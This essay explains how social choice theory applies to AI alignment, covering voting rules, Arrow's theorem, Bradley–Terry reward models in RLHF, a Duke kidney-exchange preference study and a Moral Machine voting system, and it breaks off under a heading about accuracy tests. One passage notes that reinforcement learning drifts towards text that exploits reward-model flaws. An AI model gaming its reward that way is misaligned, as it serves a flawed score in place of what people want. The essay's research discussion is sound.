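# From Moral Preference Surveys to Social Choice in Language Model Alignment

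## Combining preferences and training language models on comparisons

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision, and its oldest subject is elections. From about 2016, researchers in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that designs and analyses such rules, surveyed people about moral decisions, such as which patient should get a kidney, and combined the answers into a rule that an algorithm could follow. Around the same time, other researchers began to train AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour, and companies later used that method to turn raw language models into assistants. The people who make these comparisons disagree, and training combines their judgments, usually without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social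 Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should choose one, using social choice theory.

### One set of ballots, three winners

An aggregation rule takes individual preferences and returns a collective ranking or choice. Conitzer and colleagues use a small example, in which 23 voters rank three options, to show how much the outcome depends on the rule.

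| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, an option gets two points from every voter who ranks it first, one from every voter who ranks it second, and none from those who rank it last. A gets 16 points from its eight first places and 4 from the voters who rank it second, for a total of 20. B gets 18 points from first places and 6 from second places, for a total of 24. C has only six first places, worth 12 points, but 13 voters rank it second, so it wins with 25.

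Instant runoff begins by counting only first choices, with eight for A, nine for B and six for C. C, the Borda winner, has the fewest, so it is eliminated and its ballots go to their next choices, four to A and two to B. A then wins by 12 to 11.

One can also compare the options in pairs. Voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. This is called a majority cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A rule called ranked pairs resolves it by accepting the majorities in order of size, largest first, and skipping any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A, with a margin of seven, then B over C, with a margin of three, and skips A over B, with a margin of one. The resulting ranking is B, C, A, so B wins.

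So every option wins under some well-known rule, and no voter has touched a ballot.

Adding up the head-to-head votes also gives the Borda scores. C gets 15 votes against A and 10 against B, which again makes 25. B gets 11 and 13, for a total of 24, and A gets 12 and 8, for a total of 20. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this sum as an equivalent definition. The Borda count therefore ranks options by how often people prefer each one to the others, averaged over voters and opponents. Computing it requires only pairwise comparisons, the usual data for training language models, rather than full rankings.

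### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope for a cleverer rule that avoids all this. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that there is a limit to what any rule can do. He asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one and meets five conditions, here in the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them:

- It returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
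- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking (weak Pareto).
- There is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

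With more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting on pairs fails on the second condition, as the 23 voters have just shown. The Borda count fails on the last. Suppose two of the nine voters with the ranking BCA move C to the bottom, so that they now have BAC. No one has changed their mind about B against C, and the vote between those two is still 13 to 10. But C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B, still on 24, takes first place. (Those two voters like B best, so they would have a reason to cast that ballot even if it were not their honest view.)

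Most of the field has responded by giving up some independence. Conitzer and colleagues' general takeaway is that, to avoid dictators and vetoes, the collective order of two options should depend partly on what people think of other options. Another response is to collect more than rankings. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of feeling to another's, and rules that take grades from each voter escape his theorem. Reward training produces numerical scores, but its standard form does not escape the theorem this way because it starts from choices alone. An annotator who slightly prefers one answer counts as much as one who finds the other answer appalling.

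### The Bradley–Terry model

The scores come from a statistical model that is older than machine learning. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge chooses option a over option b at

P(a over b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Machine-learning researchers usually write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, so that a score can be any number, negative ones included. Substitute that into the formula, divide top and bottom by e^(r_a), and the result is

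P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The two formulas express the same model. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of about 1.10 and 0, and σ(1.10) is again 0.75. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

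Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this model to training modern neural networks. They likened it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Their annotators (people who compare outputs for training data) watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers also assumed a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right choice is obvious.

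In that setting, treating a surprising answer as a mistake was reasonable, because every annotator had the same short description of the task and people's values hardly affect their judgment of whether a robot has landed a backflip. Language model training adopted the same formula, and with it the assumption that surprising answers are mistakes.

### Training a language model, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer when they compare them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, which only continued text, and trained it on example answers to about 13,000 prompts so that it would respond to requests. The three steps that follow start from this model.

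The first step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The dataset had about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. One person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so cycles can appear only once the researchers pool the pairs from different people.

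Next comes the reward model, the model that will score outputs during the rest of the training. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its last layer, and had it output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. For each pair they computed the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer's score is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Minimizing the average loss over all pairs means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

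The formula does not include the annotator's identity. If ten annotators compare the same two answers and seven prefer the first, seven terms in the loss pull the gap between the scores up, three pull it down, and they balance at a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. The reward gap therefore shows how the annotators split, but not who was on which side.

In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this process would drift towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model. So the researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point and maximise the average of

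r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π_start(y given x) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_start is the probability that it had at the outset, and β sets the price of drifting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give the ideal solution: multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in behaviour, and Halpern and colleagues warn that minor-looking errors of aggregation can grow at this stage.

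The method worked very well. OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training sequence that includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is now used mainly for style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, which is probably where people differ most. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

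### What the score measures when people disagree

Suppose the 23 voters are annotators and A, B and C are answers to one prompt. Each annotator compares every pair, which makes 69 comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce their majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of 0 to A, 0.23 to B and 0.29 to C.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Share in the fitted model |
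|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

The fit reverses two of the three majorities and ranks C first, as the Borda count does (a theorem guarantees the match). Training the language model then amplifies the differences between the answers. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the fully trained model gives C about 62 percent of the time, B 35 percent and A 3 percent, even though more than a third of the annotators thought A was the best answer.

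Whether this result is a problem depends on why the annotators disagreed. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume people's choices reflect a true reward, with some noise. If so, the fit is working as intended. Each share is off by eight percentage points, a gap that could well arise by chance among 23 people, and a good estimator should smooth such a cycle away. But the annotators may simply want different things. In that case the cycle is real, all three answers have a claim to win, and the choice of loss function decided the winner. With 2,300 annotators divided in the same proportions, chance could no longer explain the cycle, but the fitted scores would be exactly the same.

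A routine step in preparing the data can change the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each pair of answers to its majority preference before fitting the reward model, which amounts to ranking answers by how many majority contests they win. Here each answer wins one contest, so C loses its lead and all three tie.

Agreement rates are not enough to decide which reading is right. The annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which could reflect careless answers to easy questions or honest disagreement over hard ones. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models trained on some annotators' choices could predict the choices of others. The models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of annotators in their training data and 69.6 percent of the choices of annotators outside it. The small drop suggests that the two groups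 had much in common, which favours the idea of a common standard, at least for everyday requests. But OpenAI had selected its annotators with a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly the annotators and the researchers.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on the role developers give to annotators. Annotators may stand in for the designers, in which case an annotator who disagrees with the designers has made an error. Coyne reads InstructGPT this way, partly because OpenAI chose contractors by how often they agreed with its researchers. Annotators may also be witnesses, who supply evidence about facts or what the wider community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, like a small legislature, in which case they need to be representative of the public and there is no reason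 to expect them to agree. Coyne would let the role vary with the aspect of the reply being judged. That seems right, because whether a date is correct and whether a joke is acceptable are different sorts of question, even when both arise in the same reply.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that some annotator choices express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some none at all. A choice that expresses no preference is poor evidence and also a poor vote. Even when the choices do express preferences, if annotators disagree, it is still unclear whether the fitted score estimates one truth or gives the result of a vote. This problem applies to surveys about kidney allocation as much as to chatbots.

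## The Duke kidney exchange study

Five years before InstructGPT, researchers at Duke University were working on how a machine should act on moral judgments when people's judgments differ. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, suggested collecting moral dilemmas and describing each one by the features people might find relevant, such as how urgently a patient needs a kidney or who was at fault in a car crash. People would say which action was right, and a model would learn to predict their answers. (They also sketched a second route, through game theory, in which what players owe one another depends on how they have behaved so far.)

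People would not all give the same answers. A system could follow one chosen person or group, follow only the values that everyone shares, or use a learned model of each person's values to vote on the options at hand. The paper covers voting in one sentence and leaves many details unspecified. *Social Choice for Moral AI* (Conitzer, 2023), a lecture on this research, quotes a workshop paper, also from 2017, in which three members of the group ask whose preferences should count and which voting rule to use.

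### Can a vote be wiser than the voters?

Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2017 that a machine trained on human moral judgments might do better than any individual human, because one person's idiosyncratic moral mistakes "are washed out in the aggregate". They were replying to critics who had suggested that such a machine could never do better than humans. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet worked out the arithmetic behind combining judgments in this way. If 101 people judge a case independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

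By the same arithmetic, if each person has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. So a vote can correct one person's blind spot, but not one that most of a society shares. Conitzer recognized this limit in an interview that Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*. He pointed out that the same survey a hundred years earlier would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a hundred years from now may be just as appalled by how we treat animals.

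The argument also assumes that there is a right answer. Elsewhere in the 2017 paper, the group takes the more pluralist view that a moral AI system need not dictate one true answer when people weigh loyalty or honesty differently. Together, these positions imply that some disagreements are errors and others are not, but the paper gives no test for telling them apart. Reward training has the same problem when its annotators disagree.

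A vote among models also depends on how accurate the models are. Kumar describes an early test in which the group used recommender systems, the kind of software that predicts which films a viewer will like, to predict how wrong people would find various acts on a five-point scale. In one scenario, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. The best system predicted 55 percent of the ratings correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Such a model captures some information about a person's values, but its votes would often differ from the person's own.

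### The team and its funding

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, awarded the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong $200,000, according to Duke's page on the project, Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*. The grant came from an AI safety programme in which 37 teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The technical abstract for the Duke grant already named social choice theory, alongside game theory, as a tool for weighing conflicting moral considerations. The National Science Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation also supported the work. Templeton's support included a further $205,147 in 2018,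 which Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)* lists under a successor project.

Jana Schaich Borg, a social scientist, led the project with Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong. John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also joined. He had helped write software for the national kidney exchange in the United States, according to The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* Rachel Freedman was an undergraduate, and the surveys first appear in her thesis. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives the full version, with simulations.

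The group's members had different concerns. Freedman's 2017 thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, discusses superintelligence for several pages, including the thought experiment of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips, and presents kidney exchange as one narrow case of giving machines human values. Conitzer told his interviewer that human-like AI was probably decades away, and that he was interested in the moral choices ordinary programs already make.

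### How kidney exchange works

At the start of 2016, more than 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. A kidney from a living donor usually works better, and many patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs trade, so that each donor gives to the other's patient. Three or more pairs can also trade in a cycle, with each donor giving to the next patient and the last donor giving to the first. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. For this reason, exchanges limit cycles to between two and four pairs. Many exchanges also run chains, which begin with an altruistic donor who has no paired patient.

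Computer scientists draw the pool as a graph. Each patient-donor pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. A loop of arrows is then a possible cycle of transplants. The exchange has to choose a set of cycles in which no pair appears twice, since each donor gives only one kidney. For each permitted cycle or chain c, let x_c be 1 if the exchange goes ahead with it and 0 if not, and let w_c be the total weight of its transplants. The problem is then an integer program, an optimisation in which the unknowns must be whole numbers:

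maximise the sum over all c of w_c · x_c

subject to: for each pair v, the x_c of the cycles and chains that contain v add up to at most 1

If every transplant has weight 1, this maximises the number of transplants. The problem is NP-hard once the rules allow cycles of three, and a large pool contains too many cycles to list. Freedman and colleagues build on a method by David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm. It starts with a small selection of cycles, lets each x_c take fractional values, and adds cycles until no other would improve the result. It then searches for the best whole-number solution.

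No committee could search through all the possibilities, which is one reason to leave the matching to a computer. But often there is no medical reason to choose one solution over another. For example, a patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others, leaving one pair out. Either trade produces two transplants, so the basic program treats them as equally good, and technical details of the software determine which patient goes without a kidney.

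Real exchanges adjust the weights, so their software already contains value judgments. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (Woodbury and Stewart, 2015) describes how the American national exchange did this. Each possible match received 100 points, plus 200 if donor and patient had no mismatches on the main tissue markers, 150 if the patient had once donated an organ, and 125 if the patient's immune system would reject at least 80 percent of donors. The software chose the set of exchanges with the highest point total. One transplant worth 300 points therefore counted for more than two worth 100 each, so in principle the system could arrange fewer transplants in order to satisfy a priority.

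A transplant committee was responsible for these numbers. It had technical advisers, ran simulations, and asked for public comment. A subcommittee also looked at a more ambitious design, in which software would learn the points from data to meet goals the committee set. It postponed the idea, partly because it did not yet know how to write a policy that would explain such priorities to patients fully transparently. The Duke group thought the existing weights were often opaque and ad hoc, and tried to get weights from the public instead.

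### Deciding what may count

The group began with a survey rather than a moral theory because, as Sinnott-Armstrong explains in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, the researchers never aimed to build their favourite theory into a machine and have everyone agree with them. For this first survey, they recruited 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paid them 85 cents each, and asked which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought to take into account. Each person named at least four, and then at least four that the policy ought not to take into account.

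Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They excluded medical compatibility, which the software already handles, and every category that more people had named as improper than as proper, such as race. Of the rest, age had by far the most support, with 80 mentions for and 10 against. Next came health that people can partly control, such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), and general health unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Whether the patient had dependents was a distant fourth (18 to 5), and criminal record, future prospects, contribution to society and attitude each had fewer than ten mentions in favour. The researchers kept the top three.

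This step is also a vote, and a rather rough one, because it counts only what came to respondents' minds. Freedman and colleagues point out that many more people might have said yes to criminal record if asked about it directly. The survey form also gave age as its example answer on both the "ought" and the "ought not" page, which probably raised age's totals. The cutoff at three mattered a great deal for patients with small children, because the later steps leave out dependents, even though supporters of counting them outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

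### Eight patients, 28 choices

For the second survey, the researchers limited each attribute to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people from Mechanical Turk each judged all 28 pairs in random order, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

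The instructions described two patients who had joined the waiting list at the same time, lived in the same neighbourhood, and were both compatible with a kidney that had just become available. Participants had to give it to one of them. They could not call it a tie or ask for a coin toss, so someone who thought both patients had an equal claim could not say so. Participants took seven minutes on average to complete the survey, or at most 15 seconds per pair, and the fastest took a minute and a half.

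Freedman and colleagues then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. They kept the scores as positive strengths, the model's original form, and set the highest score to 1. The table shows the share of comparisons each patient won, taken from Freedman's thesis, and each patient's fitted score.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other major illness | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
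|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 23.7% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

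Both columns rank the patients in the same order, as expected from the theorem connecting Bradley–Terry scores to the Borda count. Screen position made little difference to the scores. Half of the participants saw each pair with the positions reversed, and scores fitted separately to the two halves differ by at most 0.016.

A second fit scored the attributes instead of the patients. In that version being 70 divides a patient's score by about 11, heavy drinking divides it by about 8, and a history of skin cancer by a little over 3. Multiplying these factors together gives all eight scores, and the resulting order is again the same. (The published table lists this second set of scores in a different row order from the first, so they need realigning before anyone compares them.)

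The study departed from the 2017 proposal in one respect. It did not model individual people, so it had no individual models that could cast separate ballots. Instead, it fit a single set of scores to all 8,092 answers, just as annotators' comparisons were later used to train a single reward model. Freedman and colleagues described the fit as one specific way of aggregating moral judgments, and placed it in a tradition that treats voting as a method for estimating an underlying truth. In most reward training, the people fitting the scores do not say that they are choosing an aggregation rule.

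### What the scores leave out

An appendix to Freedman's thesis lists the counts behind the scores for all 28 pairs. In 19 of the pairs, one patient looked better on every attribute where the two differed, and participants chose that patient 94 percent of the time. The other 6 percent of answers are harder to interpret. Fourteen people gave the kidney to the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer over the healthy 30-year-old who hardly drank. Some of them were probably clicking through, but others may have thought that people who have already suffered more should be helped first, and the model cannot separate their answers from careless ones.

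The other nine pairs set attributes against each other, and here people disagreed more, with about 30 percent of the answers going against the majority. Between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker, both otherwise healthy, 62 percent chose the younger patient. Between two 30-year-olds, a light drinker with a history of cancer and a healthy heavy drinker, 70 percent chose the light drinker. Changing the attribute that the two patients had in common barely affected these results (63 and 69 percent). So the group as a whole quite consistently put age before drinking and drinking before cancer.

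However, there was wider agreement about drinking than about age. When patients differed only in how much they drank, 96 percent of answers favoured the lighter drinker. When they differed only in age, 93 percent favoured the younger patient. Nearly everyone thought that heavy drinking counted against a patient, but most of them would still favour a heavy drinker over a lighter drinker who was 40 years older. The Bradley–Terry model gives each patient only one number, which can't separately represent how many people hold a view and how much weight they give it.

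For one pair of patients, the scores and the majority vote give opposite orders. A 70-year-old light drinker in good health has almost twice the score of a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer (0.070 against 0.036), so the model predicts that 66 percent of people would give the older patient the kidney. Only 48 percent did, and the younger patient won by 151 votes to 138. With 289 people, a result that close could easily have gone the other way, but the gap between 66 and 48 percent is far too large to be chance. The older patient has the higher score because they won more votes than the younger one against each of the other six patients. This is a small example, from real data, of what Arrow's independence condition rules out, because the order of two patients depends on how people compare them with patients who may not be in the pool.

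(The researchers happened to use exactly this pair as the sample question on a conference poster. Freedman and colleagues ask there which of the two patients should get the kidney, and the honest answer from their own data is that people were split.)

In every other pair the majority agrees with the scores, and there are no majority cycles. Counting pairwise majorities instead of fitting a model would therefore only swap the fourth and fifth patients. This was an easy test of an aggregation rule because the researchers had removed the most contested attributes before the second survey, and nearly everyone agreed on the answers to most of the remaining questions.

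### Using the scores only to break ties

The scores reflect only respondents' judgments about which of two patients should get a single kidney. Respondents did not judge whether saving one patient with a high score is better than saving two with low scores, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions. Their algorithm solves the matching problem twice.

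In the first round every transplant has weight 1, as in the basic program, and the algorithm records the largest possible number of patients, Q. In the second round it replaces the weights with the patients' scores and solves the problem again, with one extra condition:

maximise the sum over all c of (total score of the patients in c) · x_c

subject to: each pair is in at most one chosen cycle, and the chosen cycles contain at least Q pairs

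Since no solution has more than Q pairs, the second round can only choose among matchings of the maximum size. In the earlier example with three pairs, suppose that the two patients with blood type B are the two between whom survey respondents were almost evenly divided. Either solution gives two transplants, so Q is 2. The patient with type A gets a kidney either way and adds the same amount to both totals, so the rule compares 0.070 with 0.036 and gives the other kidney to the 70-year-old. A narrow majority of the people surveyed preferred the other type B patient, even though the rule is supposed to follow the public's judgment.

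The condition on size is strict. In the paper's example with four pairs, a single donor with blood type O can be part of either a cycle of three or a cycle of two. The algorithm always chooses the cycle of three, even if the patient who appears only in the cycle of two is young and healthy and the two who appear only in the cycle of three are not. Freedman's thesis suggests that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. It proposes asking about different numbers of patients in future surveys, after which the scores could decide such cases too. The version the group built is much more cautious than that. It is also more cautious than the points system of the American exchange, which did not guarantee the largest number of transplants.

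### Five simulated years

To see how the tie-breaking would affect patients, the researchers built a simulator. Every day some pairs join the pool, others leave, and the algorithm looks for matches. Only half of the matches lead to a transplant, because many real matches fail when a late test shows a problem or a surgeon turns the kidney down. The simulated patients resemble those in the American exchange where data were available, and the general population otherwise. The researchers ran each version of the algorithm 20 times, simulating five years each time.

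Both versions of the algorithm matched about 62 percent of the pairs that entered. Favouring some kinds of patient could have lowered that total. Each day's matching is as large as possible, but the choice of patients affects who is left in the pool and can make later matches harder to find. The standard algorithm gave every type of patient about the same chance of a match. The version that used survey scores to break ties matched the highest-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked ones. Because the total did not change, young, healthy light drinkers gained at the expense of other patients.

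The burden fell almost entirely on pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which economists call underdemanded. These pairs are hard to match because type O patients can receive only type O kidneys and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. In a second set of runs, the researchers recorded blood types and found that the scores made a large difference to these pairs and very little to the rest, most of whom found a match under either algorithm. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood would lose a good part of an already poor chance of a match, while the same patient with an easily matched blood type would be almost unaffected.

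In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether the sizes of the scores mattered. The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's because people rarely chose against the top patient, not because the public thinks saving this patient is four times as important. So the researchers kept the order but replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993. Hardly anything changed, and several other sets of scores in the same order gave similar results. The poster concludes that the order of the scores matters but the differences between them don't.

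Mathematically, the sizes of the scores can matter as well as their order. Suppose two matchings of equal size differ only in that one includes the patients ranked first and seventh, and the other includes those ranked second and third. The original scores favour the first matching, by 1.011 to 0.339, but the evenly spaced scores favour the second, by 1.997 to 1.994. Such cases had little effect overall in the simulations, apparently because most choices are between one patient and another, where only their order counts.

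This robustness comes from using the scores only to break ties, which requires just a ranking. Training a language model also depends on the size of every difference in reward. The same Bradley–Terry fit could therefore be good enough for a kidney exchange but a poor guide for training a chatbot.

### What the researchers would not do with it

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and did not propose running a real exchange on these numbers. They say a serious version would need more than two values for age, medical advice for the people making the judgments (on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, for instance), and input from patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. They take no position on whether the simulated effects are a reason for or against prioritising patients in this way. They expect the pattern to hold in real exchanges, with most of the effect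 falling on hard-to-match pairs, but they did not test this on real data.

The sample was also unrepresentative of the public. According to Freedman, almost half of the participants were between 26 and 35, and almost three-quarters were white. A group that young might well favour a patient of 30 over one of 70 more strongly than the country as a whole would. Dickerson told The Outline that he did not think any of the researchers wanted to crowdsource organ allocation completely, and that their contribution was a more principled way of combining preferences. Later research on kidney judgments, such as *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), has considered whether quick answers about invented patients are the right preferences to combine.

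Freedman is blunter in the thesis than in the published paper about the limits of the whole approach, observing that "morality is not determined by popular vote". Freedman's example is racial bias, which an algorithm could learn from people who would themselves reject it. The study guarded against this by leaving race out of the patient descriptions. That works for open bias, but Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that subtler forms could still get in through the remaining attributes.

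They also leave open who should ultimately make the judgments. The paper notes in a footnote that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children, even though doctors are the obvious candidates for a question about transplants.

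## Voting by learned models in the Moral Machine and food donation systems

The Duke group fitted a single set of kidney scores to everyone's answers, although its 2017 proposal had been to model people separately and let the models vote. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT built a system closer to that proposal. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, cite the kidney study as parallel work but say that it involves no explicit aggregation and no voting. (Freedman and colleagues regarded the fit itself as aggregation.)

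The new system used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors say what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and someone will die either way. For example, the car might hit a wall, killing the three people inside, including a girl, or swerve into a male athlete who is crossing against the lights with his dog. Each session has 13 such choices. The data included 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The website's purpose was to study how people make these decisions, and the idea of automating them came later.

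### One model per voter, then one model

The system describes each option with 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types (a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a cat and so on), and how many there are in total. Each voter has a list of 23 weights, β, one for each number. Multiplying the weights by the numbers and adding up gives the voter's score for an option, β · x. The chance that the voter chooses option x over option z is

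P(x over z) = Φ( β · x − β · z )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a voter's weights are −0.4 for each person killed and +0.5 if the victims were crossing illegally. Killing three people who crossed illegally scores −0.7, and killing two passengers scores −0.8. The gap is 0.1, so the model expects this voter to choose the first option 54 percent of the time. The researchers chose the weights that made each voter's actual answers most probable.

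A car with failed brakes has too little time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged all the models' weights in advance. They justified this with a short proof that the averaged weights give, for every possible option, the closest match to the mean of the voters' scores.

The average list is itself a model with some randomness in it, so it gives each possible ranking of the options a probability. Noothigattu and colleagues read these probabilities as an electorate. If the model ranks the options in a certain order with probability 0.1, they treat a tenth of the voters as holding that ranking. At the moment of the dilemma, the system applies a voting rule to this electorate. (The researchers intended this only for cases in which every technical way out has failed and the law does not settle the matter.)

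### Why the voting rule hardly matters

Different rules can choose different winners from the same ballots. The researchers used a property they call swap-dominance to argue that they didn't need to worry about this, rather than to defend one rule over the others. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

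This is a demanding condition. In the earlier example with 23 voters, four people rank the options ACB but nine rank them BCA, so A does not swap-dominate B. Two people rank them CBA and four rank them CAB, so B does not swap-dominate A either. In the other two pairs, neither option swap-dominates the other, so three rules can pick three different winners.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never harms an option because someone moved it up in their ranking. The Borda count, plurality voting and many other common rules meet these conditions. Instant runoff does not, since an option can lose by gaining support. They also proved that in their statistical model, an option with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower score.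 Holding the vote therefore amounts to adding up the averaged weights for each option and choosing the one with the highest score.

The system also avoids a familiar inconsistency, in which removing losing options changes the winner. If half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v, the Borda count elects x. Without u and v, which no voter ranks first, it elects y. Such reversals would be hard to defend in a car, which will meet many different sets of options. Averaging the weights prevents them because each option's score doesn't depend on which other options are available.

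But these results apply to the electorate that the averaged model implies, which can differ greatly from the real one. Suppose half of the public would always save the passengers and the other half would always save the pedestrians, with equally strong weights. The weights cancel, so the averaged model describes a population with no preference between the two groups and treats the conflict between firm opinions as random noise. Reward training does something similar when it treats disagreement among annotators as error. In both cases, removing the disagreement allows a later step to be simple.

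Averaging also gives some voters more influence than others. The model assumes that everyone's answers are equally random, so a person who answers consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, and larger weights affect the average more. One might defend this, but the paper does not discuss it.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest, as a possible improvement, summarising the voters with a small number of models instead of one. That could represent opposing groups of voters separately. The guarantee from swap-dominance would then no longer apply, so someone would have to choose a voting rule.

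### What the accuracy tests measured

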